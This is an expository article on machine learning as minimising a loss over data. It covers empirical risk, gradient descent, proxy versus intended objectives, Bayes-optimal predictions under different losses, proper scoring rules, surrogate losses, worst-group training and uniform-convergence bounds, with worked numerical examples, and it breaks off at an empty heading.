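# Machine learning as the optimisation of an objective over data

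## Learning as minimising average loss

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Spam filters, handwritten-postcode readers and large language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece) are all built this way. The engineers choose a numerical measure of the program's behaviour on data, called the objective, and a search procedure adjusts the program to improve it. How far a finished system's behaviour reflects its objective is a long-standing question.

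### Inputs, outputs and losses

*Statistical Learning Theory* (He, 2021), a set of lecture slides from New York University, lays out the usual account in four steps. A program observes an input, it produces an output, the true outcome becomes known, and someone compares the output with the outcome. For a storm forecaster, the input is the storm's past track and other weather data, the output is a predicted position, and the outcome is the storm's actual position. The distance between the two positions is one way to grade the prediction.

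The program in the middle is a model, a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and a large language model has billions. The parameters' values determine the model's response to every input, so training a model means finding good values for them.

A loss is a number that measures how bad one output is for one example. By convention, a loss of zero means a perfect output and larger values mean worse ones (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008). The simplest choice for sorting things into categories is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For predicted quantities, a common choice is the squared error, which makes the loss for an error of ten kilometres a hundred times the loss for an error of one. When the model gives probabilities, the usual choice is the log loss,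 which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The log loss is 0 if the model gave the true outcome a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

The last part is the source of the examples. The standard theory treats each example as a random draw from a probability distribution, P, over pairs of inputs and outcomes. P covers outcomes as well as inputs because the same input can occur with different outcomes. For example, people make mistakes when labelling emails as spam, and people of the same height can differ in sex. The theory assumes that the draws are independent and that P stays the same. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress that it needs no assumption about the shape of P.

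Both assumptions can fail. A large collection of digits written by many different people comes close to an independent sample of handwriting. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a contrasting case. Testing a chemical compound is expensive, so chemists test only those they already consider promising, and the labelled examples are not a random sample of compounds in general. The second assumption fails under distribution shift, which occurs when the world changes between training and use, or when engineers deploy a system somewhere unlike where they gathered its data.

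### Risk and empirical risk

A loss grades a single output. To grade a whole model, the theory averages the loss over everything the model might meet. This average is the risk:

R(f) = E ℓ(f(x), y), for (x, y) drawn from P

Here x is an input, y is its outcome, ℓ is the loss, and E is the expected value, which is the average over all possible pairs (x, y), weighted by their probability under P. With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error.

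Nobody can compute this number in an ordinary learning problem, because computing it requires P, and nobody knows P. An engineer who knew the probability of every pair of email and label would have no need to learn a spam filter from examples. What the engineer has is a sample of n examples, and the average loss over those is the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × ( ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) )

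Every term in this sum can be computed. Empirical risk minimisation is the method of choosing the model that makes the sum smallest, in the hope that the risk will be small too.

The hope has some basis in the law of large numbers. For a model fixed in advance, the average loss on independent draws from P approaches the risk as the sample grows. But training picks the model after looking at the sample, which weakens the argument. The slides by He include an extreme case. Inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is always 1, and the sample holds the inputs 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A model that memorises these examples, outputting 1 at exactly those three points and 0 everywhere else, has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 1, the worst possible. Guarantees that a low empirical risk carries over to new cases therefore need further conditions, chiefly limits on the set of models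 that training can choose from.

### Ten tosses of a coin

The smallest useful example has no inputs at all. Someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads and three tails. The model is a single number p, the probability that it gives to heads, and the loss is the log loss. Each head costs −ln p and each tail costs −ln(1 − p), so the empirical risk is

R̂(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

If the predicted probability of heads is p = 0.5, the log loss is 0.693 on every toss, and so is the average. At p = 0.7, the loss is 0.357 for a head and 1.204 for a tail, and the average falls to 0.611. No other value of p gives a lower average, because average log loss is smallest when p equals the observed frequency of heads, which is 0.7 here.

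With one parameter, calculus can give a formula for the value that minimises the average loss. With billions of parameters there is no such formula, so engineers use gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the average loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, recalculates the slopes, and repeats. The step size sets how far each move goes.

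For the coin, it is convenient to adjust the log-odds, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of p, because every value of θ corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so no step can leave that range. Raising θ changes the loss on a head at the rate −(1 − p) and the loss on a tail at the rate p. Weighting these rates by 0.7 and 0.3 gives the slope of the average loss, p − 0.7. At p = 0.5, where θ = 0, the slope is −0.2. A step of size 1 against the slope moves θ to 0.2, which corresponds to p of about 0.55.

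| Steps taken | p | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.638 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.611 |

The steps shrink as p nears 0.7 because the slope shrinks. After ten steps, the loss matches the minimum to three decimal places, although p has not quite reached 0.7.

This arithmetic doesn't use the coin's true probability of heads. Suppose the coin is fair, which is quite possible, since a fair coin gives exactly seven heads in ten tosses about 12% of the time. Then training raised the risk from 0.693 at the starting point, p = 0.5, to 0.780 at the fitted model, p = 0.7, even though it lowered the empirical risk at every step.

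Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, learn by the same kind of step on a far larger scale. According to *Loss* (Campolo, 2025), a history of the idea of error in machine learning, backpropagation and other techniques for using measured errors to update a network's parameters date to the 1980s. Backpropagation efficiently computes all the slopes at once. In practice, engineers compute them on a small random batch of examples at a time, a variant called stochastic gradient descent. Nobody knows how to find the exact minimum of a neural network's empirical risk, so training stops when the model is good enough.

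Gradient descent's need for a slope also explains why models are often trained on a different loss from the one people care about. Under the 0-1 loss, a tiny change in a parameter usually doesn't change which answers are right, so the slope is zero and gives gradient descent no direction to move in. Engineers who want few errors therefore train on a smoother loss, such as the log loss, and count errors afterwards.

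### From Wald to Vapnik

The vocabulary of loss and risk is older than machine learning. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, introduced both in a 1939 paper and built a general theory on them. According to Campolo, that paper was also the first to use the word "loss" in its statistical sense. Wald was thinking of industrial production, where mistakes cost money.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting only part of it. The loss from accepting is zero if the share of defective items is below some threshold, and above the threshold it grows in proportion to the excess. Wald defines risk as the expected loss plus the expected cost of making the observations, whereas the machine-learning definition omits the second term. His framework includes the established theories of hypothesis testing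 and estimation as special cases.

Wald treated the loss as part of the given problem. He conceded, though, that the loss from a wrong decision could be hard to quantify, especially the loss from wrongly accepting a scientific hypothesis. Even where it could be quantified in principle, he thought a simplified loss with only the values 0 and 1 would often be adequate.

He also faced the problem of the unknown distribution. He worked out the risk of a decision rule under each distribution that might be the true one, and compared rules across all of them. Empirical risk minimisation instead replaces the risk with the average loss on the sample. Vapnik, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, stated the principle compactly for machine learning in 1991 in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, which summarises a theory that goes back to work in Russia in the 1960s. Vapnik pointed out that classical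 methods such as least squares and maximum likelihood were already instances of the principle. Maximum likelihood chooses the model under which the observed data are most probable, as in the coin calculation above. He also reported that a five-layer neural network trained to minimise empirical risk misread 5.1% of handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal database, against about 2.5% for people.

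### One formula for three stages of training

Developers typically train a large language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a score, called the reward, for each. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) explains how all three stages minimise the same quantity, the expected value of the loss ℓ(f, x) for x drawn from a distribution D. The stages differ only in what ℓ and D are.

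| Stage | What one example is | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A passage of text | Minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the passage |
| Fine-tuning on examples | A prompt with a supplied answer | Cross-entropy: the average log loss on the supplied answer |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | A prompt or task | Minus the average reward of the model's own attempts |

The first two rows have effectively the same loss as the coin example, with each next piece of text in place of a toss. They differ in the distribution, which is text at large in the first row and chosen demonstrations in the second. Reinforcement learning changes the loss. The minus sign only means that lowering the loss raises the reward. The larger difference is that the model writes the text being scored. There may still be a stored correct answer, and the reward can be as simple as 1 when the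 model's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. But the loss is an average over whatever the model might write on the way to an answer, so training has to estimate its slope from sampled attempts, using a technique called policy gradients.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a second way to put different methods in a common form, describing each by a target distribution over answers that the model should match. In supervised fine-tuning, the target puts all its probability on the correct answer. In standard reinforcement learning, it gives each answer a probability that grows exponentially with its reward.

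The shared formula is partly a matter of notation. Almost any numerical training signal can take the place of ℓ, so the fit of three methods is no evidence that they produce similar systems. The formula is useful because it separates the two choices behind every objective.

### Proxy and intended objectives

An objective consists of a loss and a distribution, and a mistake in either is enough to make the objective wrong. The intended objective is what the designers or users want, even if no one can write it down. The proxy objective, or proxy, is the measurable objective that training uses instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the intended objective the "true objective" and define the alignment problem as the gap between it and the proxy.

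One example of a faulty data distribution is a set of pictures showing cows in grassy fields. A cow detector trained and tested on these pictures learns to rely on the grass, then fails on a cow standing on sand. The loss function was sensible, and a lower average loss on the same kind of picture would not have revealed the fault.

Their example of a faulty loss is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. People often roll slowly through stop signs where the law requires a full stop, so a perfect imitator would do the same. Average loss also gives little weight to rare events. On a wide road, a human driver may keep a little to the left or the right, both harmless, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting these small variations more exactly. Suppose that a hazard appears in one example out of 10,000, and that a model gives a 50% probability to the human driver's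 swerve around it and 50% to hitting it. The log loss on that example is 0.693, which adds about 0.00007 to the average. An improvement of 0.001 on routine driving is about fourteen times as large, so a model that makes it gets the better score even if it would hit the obstacle half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a model with the lowest possible risk can still break an important requirement, if the loss penalises breaking it too lightly or the distribution gives too little weight to the situations where it matters. More data or a better search would not help. Wald wrote in 1950 that where one kind of error leads to loss of life and another only to loss of money, it may be desirable to limit the probability of the first, which minimising a plain average does not do.

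*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers some evidence on whether the choice of loss or the choice of data matters more in practice. In it, automated researchers propose ways to correct a known fault in a model, each pairing a loss with a training set. When the loss had to be plain cross-entropy, the best result closed 4.5% of the available room for improvement in safety with a free choice of data, and 6.0% with public datasets used verbatim. Adding a term based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, raised the 4.5% to 18.7%. With no restrictions the figure was 26.4%. For that fault, the loss mattered far more than the data. But the comparison covers only one fault, and in the case of the cow detector the problem lay entirely in the data. The free choice of data also did slightly worse than the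 restricted one, which suggests that luck played a large part in the search.

Occasionally the objective matches what is wanted exactly. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof-checking program decides success, then passing the check is the same as doing what was wanted. No such checker exists for a task like "drive safely and comfortably". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call mathematics exceptional in this respect, but add that even there, not every reward in use matches the goal this closely.

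## What a perfect learner would output under different criteria

A learner that knew the distribution P exactly and had unlimited computing power would avoid every problem that comes from a finite sample, but it would still have no best output until someone chose a loss. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible risk for a given loss and distribution. For each input, it outputs the prediction with the lowest expected loss, given how probable each outcome is for that input. The same distribution can therefore have different best predictions under different losses.

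Suppose a restaurant order takes 10 minutes to deliver with probability 0.4, 20 minutes with probability 0.3 and 60 minutes with probability 0.3. These are the true probabilities, so more data would not make them more accurate. The customer wants a single estimate of the delivery time.

### The best single answer for each loss

Under squared loss, the expected loss of an answer a splits into two parts. If Y is the delivery time and m is its mean, then

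E (a − Y)² = (a − m)² + variance of Y

The variance doesn't depend on a, so the best answer is the mean, 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 minutes, although no delivery takes exactly 28 minutes. Even a perfect learner cannot remove the variance, 456, from the loss.

Absolute loss is the size of the error in minutes. Raising the answer by a minute brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from the rest, so this lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above the answer. The probability above is 60% at 10 minutes and only 30% at 20 minutes, so the best answer is 20 minutes, the median.

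Quantile loss penalises an answer by α for each minute it is too low and by 1 − α for each minute it is too high. By the same reasoning, raising the answer lowers the expected loss until the probability at or below it reaches α, so the best answer is the α-quantile. With α = 0.9, the penalty for a minute of unexpected waiting is nine times the penalty for a minute of unexpected earliness, and the best answer is 60. With α = 0.5, the two penalties are equal and the best answer is the median again.

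Under 0-1 loss, the expected loss is one minus the probability of being exactly right, so the best answer is the most likely value, 10. In the table of expected losses below, the lowest entry in each column is in a different row.

| Answer (minutes) | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Quantile loss, α = 0.9 | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 780 | 18 | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 520 | 16 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
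| 28 | 456 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 1 |
| 60 | 1,480 | 32 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

When the outcome can be any number, an exact hit has probability zero, so the 0-1 criterion is usually changed to count an answer as right if it falls within some tolerance of the outcome. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, points out that the best answer is then the midpoint of the most probable interval twice as wide as the tolerance. This midpoint need not be the most likely value. With a tolerance of five minutes, the best answer for the delivery is 15, which counts as right with probability 0.7 because both 10 and 20 are within five minutes of it.

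Log loss applies when the output is a probability for every outcome. If q is the true probabilities and p the predicted ones, the expected log loss of p exceeds that of q by the sum of q ln(q/p) over the outcomes, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, the sum of q ln(p/q) is at most the sum of p − q, which is zero because p and q each add up to one. So the excess is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. For the delivery, the expected log loss is 1.089 for the true probabilities, 1.099 for equal probabilities of one third, and 1.471 for a confident forecast of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

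A person who has the whole distribution can work out 28, 20, 10 or 60 from it as needed, but someone who has only the number 28 can't recover the distribution.

For two-class classification under 0-1 loss, the Bayes-optimal predictor is the Bayes classifier, which outputs whichever class has a probability above one half. MIT's lecture notes *Classification Fundamentals* prove that no classifier has a lower probability of error. The proof compares the Bayes classifier with any other classifier at each input. Where they disagree, the Bayes classifier has chosen the more probable class, so it errs less often. Its error rate, called the Bayes error, is the average over all inputs of the smaller of the two class probabilities. If the delivery has a 30% chance of taking an hour, the Bayes classifier predicts that it won't and is wrong 30% of the time.

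A good forecaster can score badly if it reports a different quantity from the one that minimises the loss. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 days. One forecaster knew how the prices were generated and always gave the true mean. Another ignored the data and gave 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. A forecaster with the same knowledge as the first who gave the median instead scored 0.86.

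The absolute percentage error has a stronger effect. It divides the size of the error by the actual outcome, so errors on small outcomes count for more, which favours low forecasts. For the delivery, the expected percentage error is 40% for an answer of 10 minutes, 60% for 20 and 100% for 28. A restaurant that picked its forecasting system by this measure would promise 10 minutes and deliver late on 60% of orders. In Gneiting's simulation, the best forecast by this measure was as close to zero as possible. Gneiting also cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used the measure.

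Different losses can have the same best answer. The mean is the best answer under squared loss and under every other member of a large family, the Bregman functions. Some summaries of a distribution, however, are not the unique best answer under any loss that compares one forecast number with one outcome. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, the average of the outcomes beyond a chosen quantile, which financial firms use to measure exposure to large losses. Anyone who wants that number has to get it indirectly, for example by predicting the whole distribution and computing it from there.

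### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happened. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting anything other than the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if they would expect a worse score for doing so. The paper treats scores as rewards, but the definitions also apply to losses, with the sign reversed.

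For a yes-or-no event, let q be the true probability of "yes" and p the forecast. The expected log loss has the same form as the average loss in the coin example, with q in place of the observed 0.7. Its slope with respect to the log-odds of p is therefore p − q. This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the only minimum is at p = q.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Its expected value is

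q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when p = q. Both rules are therefore strictly proper.

Suppose the score depends only on whether the answer the forecast rates more probable turns out to be right. If the event's true probability is q, a forecast above one half counts as "yes" and has an expected loss of 1 − q, while one below one half counts as "no" and has an expected loss of q. No forecast has a lower expected loss than the honest one, so the rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because any forecast on the same side of one half does equally well. In the table, the event is that the delivery takes an hour, so q is 0.3.

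| Forecast probability | Log loss | Brier score | 0-1 loss | One minus the probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.3 | 0.304 |
| 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.3 | 0.420 |
| 0.49 | 0.685 | 0.246 | 0.3 | 0.496 |

The rule in the last column, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, is not proper. It differs from the log loss only in leaving out the logarithm, but a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 does best under it by reporting zero. Gneiting and Raftery show that the rule has the same fault for continuous outcomes, where it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely.

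A geometric picture explains all of these results. For any proper rule, plot the best expected score, with higher meaning better, against the true probability. The result is a convex curve, one that never bends downwards. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is the height at q of the straight line that touches the curve at p. This line never rises above the curve, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability. If the curve bends everywhere, the line meets it only at p, and the rule is strictly proper. For 0-1 scoring, the curve is a V made of two straight lines, so the line touching it at 0.3 also touches it at 0.01 and 0.49. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general form of this result, building on work by John McCarthy and Leonard Savage. It can be used to construct new strictly proper rules from convex curves.

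With perfect knowledge, all strictly proper rules have the same best forecast, but they differ in how much they penalise imperfect ones. Suppose a restaurant sends a replacement order whenever the probability of a slow delivery passes a threshold, which depends on the cost of a replacement relative to the cost of the delay. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's result that a proper score is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. Log loss therefore penalises a model much more than the Brier score does for failing to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

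These rules began as ways to judge and pay forecasters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews their more recent use in fitting probability distributions to data. The same argument applies there, with the true data distribution in place of the forecaster's belief, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains. Training on the average score then pushes the model's probabilities towards the real ones. A later section covers the effect of this on language models.

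The guarantee depends on scoring forecasts over the set of outcomes that can occur. Gneiting and Raftery report that entrants in a 2005 forecasting competition in Southampton gave smooth probability densities for quantities that took only discrete values. A density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough interval, so entrants could improve their log score by adding artificial spikes at those values. Restricting the forecasts to the values that could occur would have removed the problem.

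### Training on a substitute for the error count

The 0-1 loss gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so engineers train classifiers on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Other search methods do not avoid the difficulty. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) explain in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that, for many useful families of models, finding the member with the fewest errors on a sample is computationally intractable.

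Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model output a score f(x) whose sign is its prediction. The margin, m = y f(x), is positive when the prediction is right. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(1 − m, 0). It is positive for wrong answers and for right answers with a margin below 1. The log loss in this notation is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Both losses are convex in the score, so for models that are linear in their parameters, every local minimum of the average loss is a global minimum.

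Minimising the surrogate also minimises errors if the best score at each input has the same sign as the more probable label. Suppose that +1 means the delivery takes an hour, which has probability 0.3. The score with the lowest expected hinge loss is −1, and the one with the lowest expected log loss is ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. Both are negative, so they give the Bayes classifier's answer, "no". The log-loss score also converts back into the probability 0.3, but the hinge-loss score doesn't, because it would also be −1 if the probability were 0.01.

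Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, at every input where one class is more probable, a score of zero or with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best score. This differs from the calibration of probabilities. They prove that a convex surrogate has this property exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative. Hinge loss and log loss both meet this condition.

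They also construct a surrogate loss that fails it. The loss equals e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above zero, so it falls steadily as the margin grows, as one would want, but has a kink at zero. For any event with a probability between one third and two thirds, the score that minimises the expected loss is exactly zero. Even with unlimited data, a perfect minimiser would not show which class was more likely for an event with probability 0.4.

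Bartlett and colleagues also bound the extra error that can result from minimising a calibrated surrogate imperfectly. With hinge loss, a classifier's error rate exceeds the Bayes error by no more than its hinge risk exceeds the lowest possible hinge risk. An excess of 0.01 in hinge risk therefore means at most one extra error per hundred cases. The exponential loss, e^(−m), has a weaker guarantee, and the same excess allows up to about fourteen extra errors per hundred. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) extends calibration to problems with more than two classes and to losses other than 0-1.

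All of this assumes that the model can give any score to any input. Without that freedom, a calibrated surrogate can choose a very bad classifier. Suppose that nine orders out of ten come from 1 kilometre away and arrive on time, and the tenth comes from 10 kilometres away and arrives late. The model's score is θ times the distance, where θ is its only parameter, and a positive score predicts an on-time arrival. Any positive θ is wrong about one order in ten. The average hinge loss is

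0.9 × max(1 − θ, 0) + 0.1 × max(1 + 10θ, 0)

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.99 at θ = −0.1, where the model predicts that every order will be late and is wrong about nine in ten. The distant order outweighs the others because its score changes ten times as fast as theirs when θ changes. A model that could score the two distances separately would make no errors under the same loss.

Bartlett and colleagues wrote in 2006 that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since returned, and their average loss is not convex in their parameters, so the computational argument for convexity no longer applies to most large systems. The calibration result still holds because it concerns the best score at each input, not how that score is found. It assumes that a learner can give any input any score, and large networks come closer to meeting that assumption.

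### Averages, worst cases and regret

An optimality criterion is a rule for deciding which model is best. Every criterion so far has averaged the losses, but minimax, which Wald studied alongside risk, chooses the option whose worst loss is smallest. For the delivery, the minimax answer under absolute or squared loss is 35 minutes, halfway between the fastest and slowest possible times, and it is never off by more than 25 minutes. The probabilities don't affect this answer, which would still be 35 minutes if only one delivery in a thousand took an hour.

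Under squared loss, 35 is also the best prediction on average if 10 and 60 minutes each have a probability of one half, because it is their mean. More generally, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) proves that when the loss and the set of models are convex, and some technical conditions hold, a minimax model (one that is best in the worst case) is also best on average under some distribution from the set considered. This equivalence can fail for neural networks. The paper gives an example with two data points in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every weighting of the points leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.

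Guarding against every conceivable outcome can make a system useless, so practical versions of the worst-case criterion average within each of a few groups of cases and then take the worst of those averages. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and an engineer has to choose between two models.

| | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average error | Worst-group error |
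|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 5.25% | 10% |

The average criterion selects A and the worst-group criterion selects B. More data would not resolve this disagreement, since the error rates in the table are already exact. The choice depends on how stable the group proportions are. If the small group grew beyond about 9% of cases, B would also have the lower average error. A model's average error over any mixture of the groups can't exceed its error on the worst one, so minimising the worst-group error limits the average error however the proportions change.

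The worst-group criterion has a weakness when one group is unavoidably hard. Suppose the small group's labels are so noisy that no model can get below 38% error on it, and that model C reaches 38% there but has 12% error on the large group. The worst-group criterion selects C over A because 38% is lower than 40%, even though C makes ten more errors per hundred on the large group and only two fewer per hundred on the small one. Regret corrects for this by subtracting from each loss the lowest loss any model could achieve on that group. If the lowest possible error on the large group is 2%, A's regret is 0 points on the large group and 2 on the small one, while C's is 10 and 0, so minimising the largest regret selects A.

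A perfect learner can meet all these criteria at once if the input determines the probabilities of the outcomes in the same way for every group, because the best output for each input is then the best for every group. The criteria conflict when the model is too limited to serve every group, or when the best answer for the same input differs between groups. Suppose that deliveries in town always take 10 minutes and deliveries to a distant village always take 60, that 95% of orders come from town, and that the model cannot see the address. Under squared loss, predicting 12.5 minutes minimises the average loss, while predicting 35 minimises the loss for the worst-off group. Unlimited data would not change either number. Combining ratings from people who disagree involves a similar choice, which a later section covers.

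### Worst-group training in neural networks

Sagawa and colleagues tested the worst-group criterion on neural networks with three datasets, each containing a misleading pattern that held for most examples. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 examples were blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" were common in the contradictions, so the smallest group was sentences that contained such a word but did follow from the other sentence.

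The networks were ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both standard at the time. The new training method kept a weight for each group, raised the weights of groups with high loss, and updated the network in proportion to those weights. It took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Worst-group training achieved little at first. With standard settings, networks trained on average loss got 97.3% of test cases right on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% on the worst group. Worst-group training left the worst-group figure unchanged on CelebA and raised it by less than a point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement, although the figure for Waterbirds rose to 76.9%. They attribute the result to the networks being large enough to fit nearly every training example, so that errors appeared only on new cases. Average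 loss and worst-group loss on the training set were then both close to zero, so changing the criterion had little effect on the model.

The criterion began to matter once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large parameters heavily or by ending training early. Under the heavy penalty, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 21.3% for average-loss training and 84.6% for worst-group training. This gap exaggerates the benefit of worst-group training, because the penalty had lowered the accuracy of average-loss training from its original 60.0%. A fairer comparison tunes each method separately and includes reweighting, a simpler alternative that draws training examples from every group equally often.

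| Accuracy on the worst group | Average loss | Reweighting | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

This gain came with a drop in average accuracy of 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. On the two image datasets, reweighting produced most of the gain, so more of the benefit came from giving rare groups more weight than from the worst-group rule itself. On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training, and only the worst-group rule helped.

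Part of the remaining gap came from group size, since a network generalises less reliably from 56 examples than from thousands. Sagawa and colleagues added to each group's training loss a term inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, which pushed the network to fit small groups more closely. With the heavy penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Every version of the method needs a group label on each training example, so someone has to suspect the misleading pattern before training.

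## From a finite sample to new cases

A model can have a low empirical risk but a high risk, like the memorising model in the first section. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's risk and its empirical risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that a small gap doesn't make a model good. A spam filter that misjudges 40% of the training emails and 40% of new ones has no gap. A small gap means only that the training error is a reliable estimate of the error on new cases.

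For example, a physicist might measure the force needed to drag objects of different weights over a rough surface and find that the measurements lie almost on a straight line. The line misses most of them slightly, while a winding curve can pass through every one and so has an empirical risk of zero. If either the line or the curve is the true relationship, the other will be badly wrong between the measurements, but the physicist cannot tell from the measurements alone which is true.

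### Three sources of error

The risk of a trained model exceeds the lowest possible risk by the sum of three errors. The approximation error is the excess risk of the best model in the family that training searches. The estimation error is the further increase from choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk instead of the one with the lowest risk. The optimisation error is the change in risk from stopping training somewhere other than the minimum of the empirical risk.

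The ten coin tosses from the first section illustrate all three errors. If the coin is fair, the lowest possible log loss is 0.693. The family of all values of p includes 0.5, so its approximation error is zero. Seven heads in ten tosses give p = 0.7, which has a risk of 0.780, so the estimation error is 0.087. If training stops after one step, at p = 0.55, the risk is 0.698 and the optimisation error is −0.082. This error is negative because further training would move p towards 0.7 and away from 0.5. Stopping early can improve a model's results on new cases for the same reason. An engineer who assumed that the coin favoured heads, and allowed only values of p from 0.6 upwards, would add an approximation error of 0.020, which more data could not remove.

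Enlarging the family lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but tends to raise the estimation error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that theory can bound the estimation error without any knowledge of P, whereas the approximation error depends on how well the engineer understood the problem when choosing the family.

### A guarantee for a million candidates

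The simplest guarantee starts with one classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Its empirical risk R̂ under 0-1 loss is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and its risk R is the expected value of that average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by more than ε:

probability that |R̂ − R| > ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof takes the exponential of s times the total deviation, where s is any positive number. Because the examples are independent, the expected value of this exponential is a product of n factors. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the average lies more than ε above its expected value is then at most e^(ns²/8 − nsε). This bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers deviations below the expected value, which gives the factor of 2.

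With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.03, the limit is 2e^(−18), or about three in a hundred million. But training compares many classifiers and keeps the one with the highest score, and that score can be due to luck. If a million classifiers guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them gets every answer right.

The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For a million classifiers, the sum is a million times three in a hundred million, or about 3%. With N candidates and an allowed failure probability δ, solving for ε gives

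ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is √(17.5/20,000), or 0.0296. So with probability at least 95%, training error and true error differ by no more than about 3 percentage points for every candidate at once, including the one training selects. The selected model's true error is then also within about 6 points of the best candidate's, because its training error may be up to 3 points too low and the best candidate's up to 3 points too high.

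The number of candidates has a weak effect on the margin because it enters through a logarithm. The margin is 1.4 points for a single candidate, 3.0 for a million and 3.5 for a billion. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the margin. The figure for a single candidate explains why engineers keep a test set out of training. They fix the model before opening the test set, so 10,000 test examples measure its error to within 1.4 points, however many models were considered during training.

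### Infinite families

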